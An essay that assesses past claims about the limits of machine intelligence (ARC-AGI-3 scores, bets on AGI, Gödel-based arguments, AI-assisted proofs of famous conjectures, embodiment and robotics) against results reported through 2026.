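Version 3 has two scores for the same model because it was tested with two setups of the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what it can remember. In the foundation's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that this discarded the model's reasoning after each move. Two settings, one that kept the reasoning and one that condensed long histories, raised scores substantially, and the foundation now reports both results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7 per cent for $26,098 with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent for $18,817 with OpenAI's settings.

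*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin 2026) discounts the higher figure because of the gap. But the human players did not lose their train of thought after every move, so the higher figure seems the fairer comparison with them. The lower figure still deserves some weight, because a person forced to rely on notes would probably score higher than 62.7 per cent.

People remain far cheaper. The foundation paid its testers about $12.78 for each game attempted, while Astra's better run cost about $139 a game even when spread over all 135 games, more than it played. But Astra won on the number of actions needed, the measure the test was built around. With the settings that preserved its reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the human reference on 96 per cent of levels. The designers had expected that a program might finish the games but would need much more trial and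 error than a person.

Version 1 lasted five years, version 2 at most fifteen months and version 3 a little over five months. The times must have shortened partly because companies put in more effort, since few cared about the puzzles in 2019. Models' familiarity with the puzzles also contributed. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) noted that a Google model used the puzzles' usual colour code in its reasoning although nobody had told it the code, which means that its training data included material about ARC. That makes scores on versions 1 and 2 somewhat less convincing. It matters less for version 3, where the model has to discover the rules of each hidden game by playing.

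### Bets

Several sceptics have offered to bet against predictions of human-level AI. In 2022 Elon Musk said he would be surprised if there were no artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, offered him a bet, which he did not accept. Two years later Musk predicted AI smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet again, and an investor proposed raising the stake to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk did not accept that bet either, and he would have lost it, since his 2025 date claim has *failed*.

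In June 2022, Alexander bet $100 against a reader, Vitor, who doubted that image generators would soon learn to show the objects in a prompt in the right relation to one another. The test was five prompts, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a program got three of the five right at least once in ten attempts each. He claimed victory after three months, withdrew the claim when readers disputed the pictures, and said in July 2025 that he had won with a newer OpenAI model.

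Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated December 2024, sets out the most carefully defined bet. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus wins otherwise. If Brundage loses, he pays $20,000 to charity; if Marcus loses, he pays $2,000. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and producing Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. A panel of judges decides, and ten separate specialist systems would not count.

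The bet is still undecided. Astra's games are directly relevant to the video game task, and this year's AI proofs of famous conjectures are relevant to the discoveries task. But Marcus wins if AI fails at only three tasks, and two on the list depend on literary judgement, so Brundage could be right about most of the list and still lose.

### Bad tests or uneven progress

Kocijan and colleagues hold that programs passed each test because it was a poor measure of common sense. Another explanation is that models are acquiring common sense, but unevenly. If programs were only learning the tests, everyday failures should have stayed as common while scores rose, but they have not. The cookies, the juice, the pushed table and Alice's sisters were all ordinary questions outside any benchmark, and later models answer them. It is also hard to see what shortcut would get a program through a game whose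 rules it has never met. The first explanation accounts for a good part of the early scores on the Winograd schemas, but for very little on version 3.

Good test scores are still a poor guide to everyday competence. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported users' complaints about a model that had just scored 100 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Unlike a job, the games have fixed rules and a definite end. Models may also fall short partly because they learn little on the job.

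The claim that common sense comes only from living as a human being has therefore *failed but was right about the methods of its day*, if the standard is an ordinary adult's written answers to everyday questions. Cyc stalled much as Dreyfus said it would. His defenders can correctly reply that chatbots learned from text written by people with bodies and needs, so the common sense still came from human lives. That would be a serious objection to anyone who thought a machine could have worked it all out alone. But Dreyfus claimed that a machine would have to live such a life itself, and none of these chatbots has.

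## Mathematics and the argument from Gödel's theorem

Symbolic AI failed at common sense because nobody could write it down as rules. Mathematics was different, because by the 1920s logicians had written rules for arithmetic and set theory that a machine could follow. Dreyfus expected computers to do well on proofs that a mechanical procedure can settle and to make little progress on the rest. Other critics made the only substrate claim that rests on a theorem. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every such set of rules, if consistent, leaves some true statements unprovable, and these critics argued that human mathematicians can see that those statements are true.

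### What Gödel proved

A *formal system* consists of starting statements, called axioms, and rules for deriving more statements, all explicit enough for a machine to check whether a text is a proof. The system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved.

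Gödel showed how to build such a statement. He gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that "this is a proof of that formula" became a relation between two numbers, which the system can check by calculation. He then constructed a sentence, G, which states, through these codes, that no number codes a proof of G. If the system proved G, some number would code that proof. The system could confirm this by calculation, so it would also prove that G is false, which would make it inconsistent. A consistent system therefore never proves G, and since that is what G states, G is true.

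The system can carry out this reasoning too, so it can prove the statement "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which is impossible. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, a result known as the second incompleteness theorem.

### Lucas and Penrose

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas gave the argument from Gödel its best-known form. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasoned as follows:

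1. A machine that follows fixed rules is a physical version of a formal system, and the statements it can produce as true are the ones the system can prove.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a sentence G that it cannot produce as true.
3. We can see that G is true.
4. So the machine is not an adequate model of the mind, and the same holds for every other machine.

Turing's theorem about the limits of computers is easier to prove than Gödel's and applies to computers directly, but Lucas later explained that he chose Gödel's because it raises questions of truth. He did not say that thinking needs living tissue, and he allowed that engineers might one day build something complicated enough to have a mind, but said it would no longer be a machine in his sense.

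Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on black holes, took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematicians do not find out what is true by following any procedure that they could know to be sound, meaning that it never yields a falsehood. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that the second book contains two separate arguments. In Chalmers (1995), *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, he called the less noticed one much more interesting. In outline:

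1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added statement that F captures my reasoning.
3. Since F′ is sound, its Gödel sentence is true.
4. I have just reached that sentence by reasoning from my supposition. But F′ contains everything I could conclude from the supposition, and F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
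5. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture my reasoning, whatever F may be.

Penrose did not believe in a soul, so he needed a physical process that no computer can reproduce. Because a computer can calculate what the known laws of physics predict, at least as probabilities, he looked for a new law. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of two positions until something makes it settle into one. Penrose proposed that gravity makes it settle, sooner for larger masses, and that the outcome is neither random nor computable. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that the brain uses this process in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells.

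In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that such combinations in a warm brain would break down within about a ten-trillionth of a second, while nerve cells take thousandths of a second to fire. Defenders of the proposal have calculated longer times. Penrose and Hameroff had earlier replied to two other critics, Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland, calling their arguments misleading and in some respects factually incorrect. Even solid evidence of quantum effects in microtubules would not be enough to establish Penrose's claim, because ordinary quantum mechanics is computable. He also needs evidence that the outcomes follow an uncomputable law, which nobody has found.

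### Where critics say it breaks

The usual objection is to Lucas's third step. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that Gödel's reasoning establishes only "if the system is consistent, then G", which the machine can also prove. To assert G itself, a person has to know that the system is consistent.

We may have good reason to think that a simple system is consistent. A system that captured everything a human mathematician can do would be vastly more complicated, and people have been wrong about much simpler ones. In 1902 Gottlob Frege was about to publish the second volume of his work on the foundations of arithmetic when Bertrand Russell showed him that the axioms he had spent years on were inconsistent.

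Chalmers raised a related objection to Penrose's second argument. A reasoner who is certain of being sound, and who can reason about that certainty, runs into a contradiction even without assuming that a formal system captures the reasoning. So the contradiction counts against the second step, the claim to know one's own soundness. On this view, no reasoner of any kind can be perfectly certain of never going wrong.

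Another objection is that a machine can be extended to prove G. A program can add G to the system as a new axiom, then add the enlarged system's new Gödel sentence, and so on. Lucas replied that a machine that does this still has a Gödel sentence of its own, which a person can see to be true. The statistician I. J. Good answered that people cannot continue the process indefinitely either. After infinitely many additions, somebody has to find a way to describe the whole series and continue past it, and then do the same at ever higher levels. No mechanical method covers all these levels, and there is no sign that people have a method that does.

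Such a blind spot also does not prove inferiority. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself. Turing had anticipated this in 1950, when he wrote that beating one machine does not mean beating all machines at once.

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded from his theorem only that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that people can never solve. He hoped the first was true, but he presented the question as open.

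### Penrose's replies

In 1996 Penrose replied to nine reviewers of *Shadows of the Mind*. One was the Stanford logician Solomon Feferman, who had examined the book's logic in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995). Penrose admitted some technical slips but held that they did not affect his conclusion.

He and Lucas both answered the objection that mathematicians make mistakes by saying that these are lapses, which people recognise and correct when somebody points them out. This is a fair description of individual errors, but it does not show that the corrected beliefs of all mathematicians are consistent, as the argument requires. Frege's axioms, for example, looked correct until someone found a contradiction in them.

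Penrose also thought it implausible that we follow a procedure too complicated for us to understand. He argued that natural selection would not have given our ancestors a hidden method for advanced mathematics, and that mathematicians insist on seeing why each step is right rather than "bow down to the authority of some obscure rules". But a proof can consist of simple steps even if the process that found it is too complicated to understand. Abilities that evolved for other purposes could also be useful for mathematics.

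Penrose's third reply applies directly to current AI. Engineers might build a mathematical robot by training it, without understanding the result, but they would still know the training procedure. So one could define the set of everything the robot would assert with complete confidence, and this set would have a Gödel sentence. *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (Moravec 1995) discusses the dialogue Penrose wrote to illustrate this, in which Albert Imperator questions an advanced robot. The robot is sure that it and its fellow robots never make a mistake in such assertions. Imperator shows the robot that it cannot keep this belief and also believe that its makers' procedure produced it.

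The robot could escape the argument by giving up the belief that it is infallible. Today's models are trained, and their makers could in principle write down every weight. But nobody supposes that their outputs are all true, so nobody can see that their Gödel sentences are true. Turing said in 1947 that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. Models work on mathematics by making many fallible attempts and checking them, much as people do.

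### What the argument predicts

The strict claim is that human mathematicians can establish truths that no possible program can. A record of proofs could not refute this, because even if computers had proved every theorem that people have proved, people might still be able to prove one that no program could. A record could not confirm it either, because a program can reproduce any finite list of theorems by storing it.

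Gödel's theorem also gives little guidance about where machines should have trouble. A Gödel sentence is a statement that no number codes a certain proof, and mathematicians almost never work on such statements. But many famous conjectures have the same general form. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is equivalent to the statement that no whole number above 5,040 breaks a certain inequality about the sum of its divisors. The theorem shows that a consistent system must fail to prove some true statements of this form, but not that the Riemann hypothesis is one of them.

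Penrose did expect a difference in performance. He held that a computer could not completely imitate a conscious person, and that questioning it for long enough would expose it. Since he did not say how long, this claim cannot be refuted either. He gave a more definite example in *Shadows of the Mind*, a chess position that any beginner could draw by staying behind a wall of pawns. The program Deep Thought took a rook, which opened the wall, and lost. Penrose concluded that it did not understand what a wall of pawns does. According to the magazine Plus's summary of the book, mathematicians reach conclusions through a mysterious process of insight that lies beyond step-by-step computation.

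A forecaster can draw from this argument the claim that machines would lack mathematical insight and so could not solve hard new problems. The claim can be tested against two human standards, a very gifted student facing unfamiliar competition problems and research mathematicians facing a problem they have failed to solve. Optimists' predictions about the second standard were wrong for a long time, beginning with Simon's prediction in 1957 that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years.

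### Competition problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students have two days to solve six problems, each requiring a full proof. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Both worked in ordinary language within the students' time limits. Google's engineers had given their system a collection of good solutions and general advice on such problems, but nobody helped with the contest problems.

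The contest's own coordinators marked Google's proofs, and former medallists marked OpenAI's. Neither set was checked by computer. The company Harmonic had its system write solutions to five of the problems in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small program called the *kernel* checks every step. A handful of students still scored full marks, so the best people remained ahead that summer.

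### Navier–Stokes

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* gave a proof that it can, both in writing and in Lean. The proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

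People had done much of the groundwork. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build such flows, which the mathematician Terence Tao described that day. The method starts with a smooth flow and adds small, rapid ripples, which the flow amplifies until they take over, then repeats this with finer ripples. Tao (2026) was writing about proofs for related equations by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, who had also relied heavily on AI. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

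In November Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the stronger result that breakdown can happen with no outside force, again with AI and in Lean. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they followed a route specialists had expected to work. They computed an approximate flow that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact one lies nearby.

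A Lean check covers only what is written in Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alexander Bastounis and two colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. The theorem is still proved, but the check does not show that the written argument is correct.

### Matrix multiplication

The method schools teach for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a faster method, and over the following decades others lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the limit to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4, and on November 24 it released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better. With the 9/4 method, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8 for very large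 tables.

Outside researchers have re-proved the October result, and the November paper comes with a Lean formalization of the exponent. The answer is relevant to the question of insight because the experts expected a different one, so the model cannot simply have filled in the details of a conclusion they already believed.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers. Under the hypothesis, apart from a known series of exceptions, the function is zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. If this is true, the number of primes up to x always differs from its expected value by not much more than the square root of x. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof also covers a wider family of similar functions.

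Alpöge's own part was substantial. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a note in which he wrote that he had Claude try to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided it to the right version of the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof imitates a method from another part of number theory, which needs functions that are zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these functions, so the proof uses a chain of constructions called theta lifts instead. Claude suggested how long the chain had to be.

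*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof was published only in Lean, as about 17 million lines of code containing some 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge did not publish the prose version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiles, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted beforehand. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

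That guarantee assumes ordinary set theory, which, by Gödel's theorem, nobody can prove consistent without assuming something stronger. Any person or program that trusts the checkers therefore relies on an assumption. The checkers had also needed repair. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that as AI models became good at finding bugs this year, several turned up in Lean's kernel and in other checkers, which is why he wrote one of the two verified checkers.

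Few people expected the proof so soon. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050, and that experienced forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance of any further Millennium Prize problem being solved by the end of the year. They misjudged the date, as Hut and Levy did with Go, but did not think machines incapable of the proof.

### Scoring insight

The expectation that machines would lack the insight to solve hard new problems has *failed*. Penrose considered systems that learn and ruled them out too, so the expectation can't be credited as right about the methods of its day. The strict claim is *not testable*, and the argument for it still gives no reason to think we know that we are consistent.

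A defender could rightly point out that people supplied some of the insight, and Alpöge's proof is a joint work. But OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, and most of them took a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres summarises. Not all of those results have been through the strictest Lean checks.

Search alone, the explanation offered for Deep Blue, doesn't account for this success, even with thousands of agents trying ideas and Lean rejecting the bad ones. If each step of a proof offered only two options, a 300-step proof would have about 10⁹⁰ possible paths, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A system that finds a proof must therefore be choosing its steps well, which we call insight when a mathematician does it.

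Lucas died in 2020. Penrose, now 95, still holds his view. A week before the Riemann proof, Ganglani (2026), in *AI Cracked Gödel's Notebooks*, described him as unimpressed by AI's part in deciphering Gödel's private notes. In interviews since chatbots appeared, Penrose has called "artificial intelligence" a misnomer because, he says, real intelligence requires consciousness. That is a claim about what "intelligence" means, so no proof can refute it.

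The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede raise a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof must be something people can share, follow and learn from, and that what Alpöge released does not qualify. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł, quoted in Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (2026), said that the question in mathematics is why something is true and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all".

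Those who make this complaint have not moved the standard to escape a defeat, since mathematicians made the same complaint in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check well over a thousand cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. But the current complaint concerns one proof in its present form, and it does not rule out a machine helping to write a better one. On the day Alpöge released his 17 million lines, he, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu also published an AI-assisted proof that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down. Tao called that proof human-readable.

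## Bodies, hands and driving

In the summer of 2026, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that no laboratory had demonstrated a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered house with steps. A few months later, a mathematician and an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis. People often conflate two conclusions they draw from contrasts like this. One is that a system without a body cannot think, and the other is that physical skill is harder for machines than abstract thought. The contrast is good evidence that physical skill is harder, but it counts against the claim that thinking needs a body, because the systems that do mathematics have none.

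### Whether thinking needs a body

Brooks built mobile robots at MIT in the 1980s, when most AI researchers were writing programs that reasoned with symbols. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks 1990), he proposed the *physical grounding hypothesis*, that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world, which requires sensors and motors. He dismissed typed input and output because they "are not physically grounded". He also thought a robot needed no detailed internal description of its surroundings, since it could always look again.

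Brooks's robot Herbert wandered around offices and collected empty drink cans from desks. A laser scanner steered Herbert until its arm faced a can, but sent no signal to the arm. The arm started moving when wheel sensors showed that the robot had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can. No part of the robot held a plan for fetching cans. Brooks expected more complex behaviour to emerge as engineers added more layers of simple behaviours like these. When critics listed things his robots could not do, he replied that nobody dismisses the intelligence of elephants because they don't play chess.

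Mitchell made a broader version of the case in 2021, when she called the idea that intelligence is all in the brain a fallacy. She compared neural networks to a brain in a vat, which takes in data without acting on anything. She drew her evidence from *embodied cognition*, a research programme whose supporters hold that people build even abstract concepts out of perception, movement and emotion. The brain areas involved in thinking are richly connected to those that control the senses and muscles, and people describe abstract things in bodily terms, as when they talk of grasping an idea. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence*, went further and called interaction with the real world essential to general AI. They cite the psychologist Linda Smith, who stressed that infants learn how objects behave by touching and handling them.

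This is good evidence about how people acquire concepts, but it doesn't rule out other ways. Brooks had said that evidence should decide the matter, and some has since come from models trained on text, which converse, translate and answer everyday questions about objects they have never handled. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks acknowledged that language models had succeeded without any of the expected grounding in experience, and that this had surprised most researchers, including him.

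As a claim about reasoning and conversation, the physical grounding hypothesis *failed but was right about the methods of its day*. Symbolic programs stalled largely because people had to supply every connection between the symbols and the world. Brooks had not considered the method that succeeded, and he wrote in a footnote to the 1990 paper that his own approach had nothing to do with neural networks. Defenders can reply, as Dreyfus's can, that people with bodies wrote the text the models learned from, but that reply gives up the original claim, which ruled out systems that deal only in typed words.

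Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, try to keep the part of the idea that they think is right. By grounding they mean a consistent link between symbols and something outside them, and by embodiment they mean presence in physical space. They take intelligence to consist of four abilities:

- *Prediction.* Language models show that this needs no grounding at all.
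- *Motivation.* An agent has to rank some states as better than others, so it needs something outside its symbols to give them value.
- *Understanding causes.* An agent has to act and see what changes, which it can do in a digital environment with consistent rules.
- *Learning from experience.* This also needs feedback, but programs have learned Go and chess without touching a board.

They imagine a language model that earns money online by selling code, deciding for itself what to try next, while a cooperative person passes the anti-robot checks. The games in the third version of ARC, whose rules GPT-6 Astra had to work out by playing, are better evidence for their view than this thought experiment.

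The argument depends heavily on the definition of intelligence. Ma and Narayanan concede that physical intuition may need a body, but say that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. They also thought AI would probably arise first in systems with bodies, because realistic digital environments are hard to build. On present evidence, the most capable systems have no bodies.

Bakshi (2026) defends the other side in *What General Intelligence Requires*, which lists 23 constraints on general intelligence that he thinks models cannot meet simply by getting larger. One is that symbols must connect to something other than symbols. People make that connection through their senses and movements, and Bakshi adds that an agent without it could not serve as a witness or make a contract. Because he accepts that humans are the only known example of general intelligence, he keeps a constraint only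 if any general intelligence would need it. But the evidence that people build concepts from bodily experience cannot show that every general intelligence would need such a connection, because it comes only from humans. And if courts refused to hear a machine as a witness, that would be evidence of its legal standing, not its abilities.

The claim that a system without a body cannot *really* understand what it says is a meaning claim, and *not testable*.

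### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around would be very hard, and perhaps impossible. This contrast is now called Moravec's paradox. He explained, in a passage Mitchell quotes, that the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement contain a billion years of experience of how to survive, while deliberate reasoning is "the thinnest veneer of human thought". Walking seems easy because people are unaware of the work their brains do to control it.

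Brooks had made the same point with a timetable. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago. People in roughly their present form appeared 2.5 million years ago, so they have existed for less than a tenth of one per cent of that time, and writing is under 5,000 years old. He inferred that reasoning is fairly simple once a creature can move around and react. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) adds that people are bad at chess because their ancestors' survival never depended on it, so a machine does not need to be very good to beat them.

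The explanation fits chess and hands well, but some other cases badly. Animals recognised objects by sight hundreds of millions of years before anyone proved a theorem, yet neural networks matched people at naming objects in photographs years before AI systems proved famous conjectures. In 2016 the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng offered the rule of thumb that AI could soon automate any mental task a person does in under a second, which is nearly the reverse of the paradox. Mitchell cites this as a typical mistake, but it worked well for recognition tasks.

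The supply of training data explains the order at least as well. The internet holds vast amounts of text and labelled pictures, and a program can produce its own games of Go, but no similar supply exists for handling objects. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, told The Robot Report that it is extremely difficult for a robot to pick up a glass, because it must locate the glass exactly, move its fingertips there and close them in the right way. To measure the shortage of data, he estimated that a person would take about 100,000 years to read the text available for training language models, which is far longer than all the recorded practice robots have.

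Both explanations predict that robots will be slow to match human hands, so the delay doesn't favour either. If robots improved rapidly once companies had collected enough data, that would suggest that evolutionary age had mattered mainly because nobody had written down the oldest skills.

### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen no earlier than a certain year. The latest scores are in his 2026 article on clearing out the list.

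| Prediction made in 2018 | Date | Brooks's score by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in part of a major US city, with pick-up and drop-off anywhere | Not before 2032 | Waymo looks like this, but people help the cars |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Right, called early |
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | None shown yet |
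| Robot that physically helps old people with several tasks, such as washing | Not before 2028 | Right, called early |
| Robot in use that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Not before 2028 | Right, called early |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Undecided |

Brooks's record is much better than the optimists'. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) also tracked twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that company executives made around 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and he found that none had come true. Elon Musk's 2019 promise of a million fully self-driving Teslas within a year also failed.

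A forecast that something will happen "not before" a given date is easier to get right, since slow progress for any reason makes it correct. Brooks also grades his own forecasts a little generously. He counts language models as the "next big thing" beyond deep learning that he had predicted for 2023 to 2027, but language models are deep learning. For his forecast about 50 cities, he agreed to count taxis that get help from remote staff, and was still right. If those taxis also count for his forecast about one city, that forecast has very nearly failed, and it holds only because it included the word "anywhere". He complains that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his house.

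In 2025 he also predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. But he expects specialised machines to do well, and a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes.

### The match and the numb fingertips

Brooks gave his reasons in September 2025. Companies building humanoid robots hoped to train them the way others had trained chatbots, by feeding a neural network huge amounts of data. Figure and Tesla, two of the best-known companies, planned to rely on video of people doing chores.

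He argued that learning had worked for speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to record them in a form that kept what mattered. Telephone engineers, for example, had spent decades finding out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and play back touch. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip, and a video captures nothing they detect.

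His most vivid evidence is a pair of films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it round, and takes about four times as long.

But she does light it, though she could still feel with the rest of her hand. The film shows that touch makes people faster and surer, not that the task is impossible without it. Brooks also once expected, wrongly, that language would need grounding in experience. There is a good reason touch might be different. Writers often mention what things weigh and how they break, so text contains a lot of second-hand knowledge about them, whereas a film of a hand rarely shows how hard it is squeezing.

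### What robots did in 2025 and 2026

Brooks recommended a set of fifteen challenges by his colleague Benjie Holson, all of which an eight-year-old can do. They include cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand and hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out. In December 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tried a number of them, using robots with cameras and simple two-fingered grippers but no sense of touch. People first demonstrated each task by operating the robots remotely for less than nine hours. The robots washed a greasy pan, opened a door, used a key and cleaned peanut butter off a gripper, and succeeded in roughly half of their attempts. They couldn't do the shirt task because the gripper did not fit inside the sleeve.

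That is quick progress on tasks Brooks had picked as examples, and it weakens the strong form of his argument, that robots can't learn such tasks without touch data. But a robot that fails half the time after training on a single task is still far from matching an eight-year-old's abilities.

Robots do better in places that people have arranged for them. Figure reported that its humanoids had worked for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina and loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts. The company aimed for the robots to place more than 99 per cent of the parts correctly in each shift. The parts and the fixture were always the same.

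Long and varied chores are much harder. The BEHAVIOR Challenge of 2025 set 50 household tasks in simulated homes and gave entrants 10,000 demonstrations by human operators. The winning program scored 26 per cent, including credit for tasks it only partly finished. Small errors add up over a long task, so a robot that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step task only about 36 per cent of the time.

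Humanoid robots often get more human help than viewers realise. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that companies showed films of humanoids handling objects by themselves, but that every demonstration he knew of in front of an audience had a human operator. Plans for home use also relied on remote operators. The company 1X, which began taking orders for a $20,000 home robot in October 2025, offered to have an employee control it for chores it had not learned. Also in January 2026, Figure released a film of a humanoid unloading and refilling a dishwasher for four minutes without help, though one filmed run doesn't show how often the robot succeeds. Its hands had touch sensors, so the company had at least partly accepted Brooks's point about touch.

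According to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (April 2026), robots make precise, repeated motions well in controlled settings but still adapt badly to unfamiliar objects, surfaces and forces. The survey *Physical AI* (October 2026) leaves open whether present methods can do more than add to the tasks robots have practised. The claim that robots cannot match ordinary human hands in unfamiliar places is therefore *standing so far*. The part of Moravec's remark about perception has largely *failed*, but the part about mobility is *standing so far* for cluttered homes.

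### Turning left across traffic

Driving is the physical skill that machines have come closest to mastering. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane expected computers to take over jobs that people could reduce to written rules. They doubted that this method would work for tasks such as turning left across oncoming traffic, because they found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce what a driver does.

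In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles over about 140 miles of desert. The best vehicle travelled less than eight miles, which seemed to support doubts that computers could drive. In 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course. In 2007 six completed a race on closed streets, where they had to turn across moving traffic. In October 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless-car project, opened a taxi service near Phoenix to the public with nobody at the wheel.

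By August 2025 Waymo had roughly 1,800 cars in five cities, according to an estimate that Brooks cites. Early in 2026 the company reported more than 400,000 rides a week and planned to reach ten cities that year.

The best safety figures come from Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, who in 2025 analysed 56.7 million miles driven without anyone at the wheel. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than estimated for human drivers in the same cities, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, the kind that a bad left turn causes.

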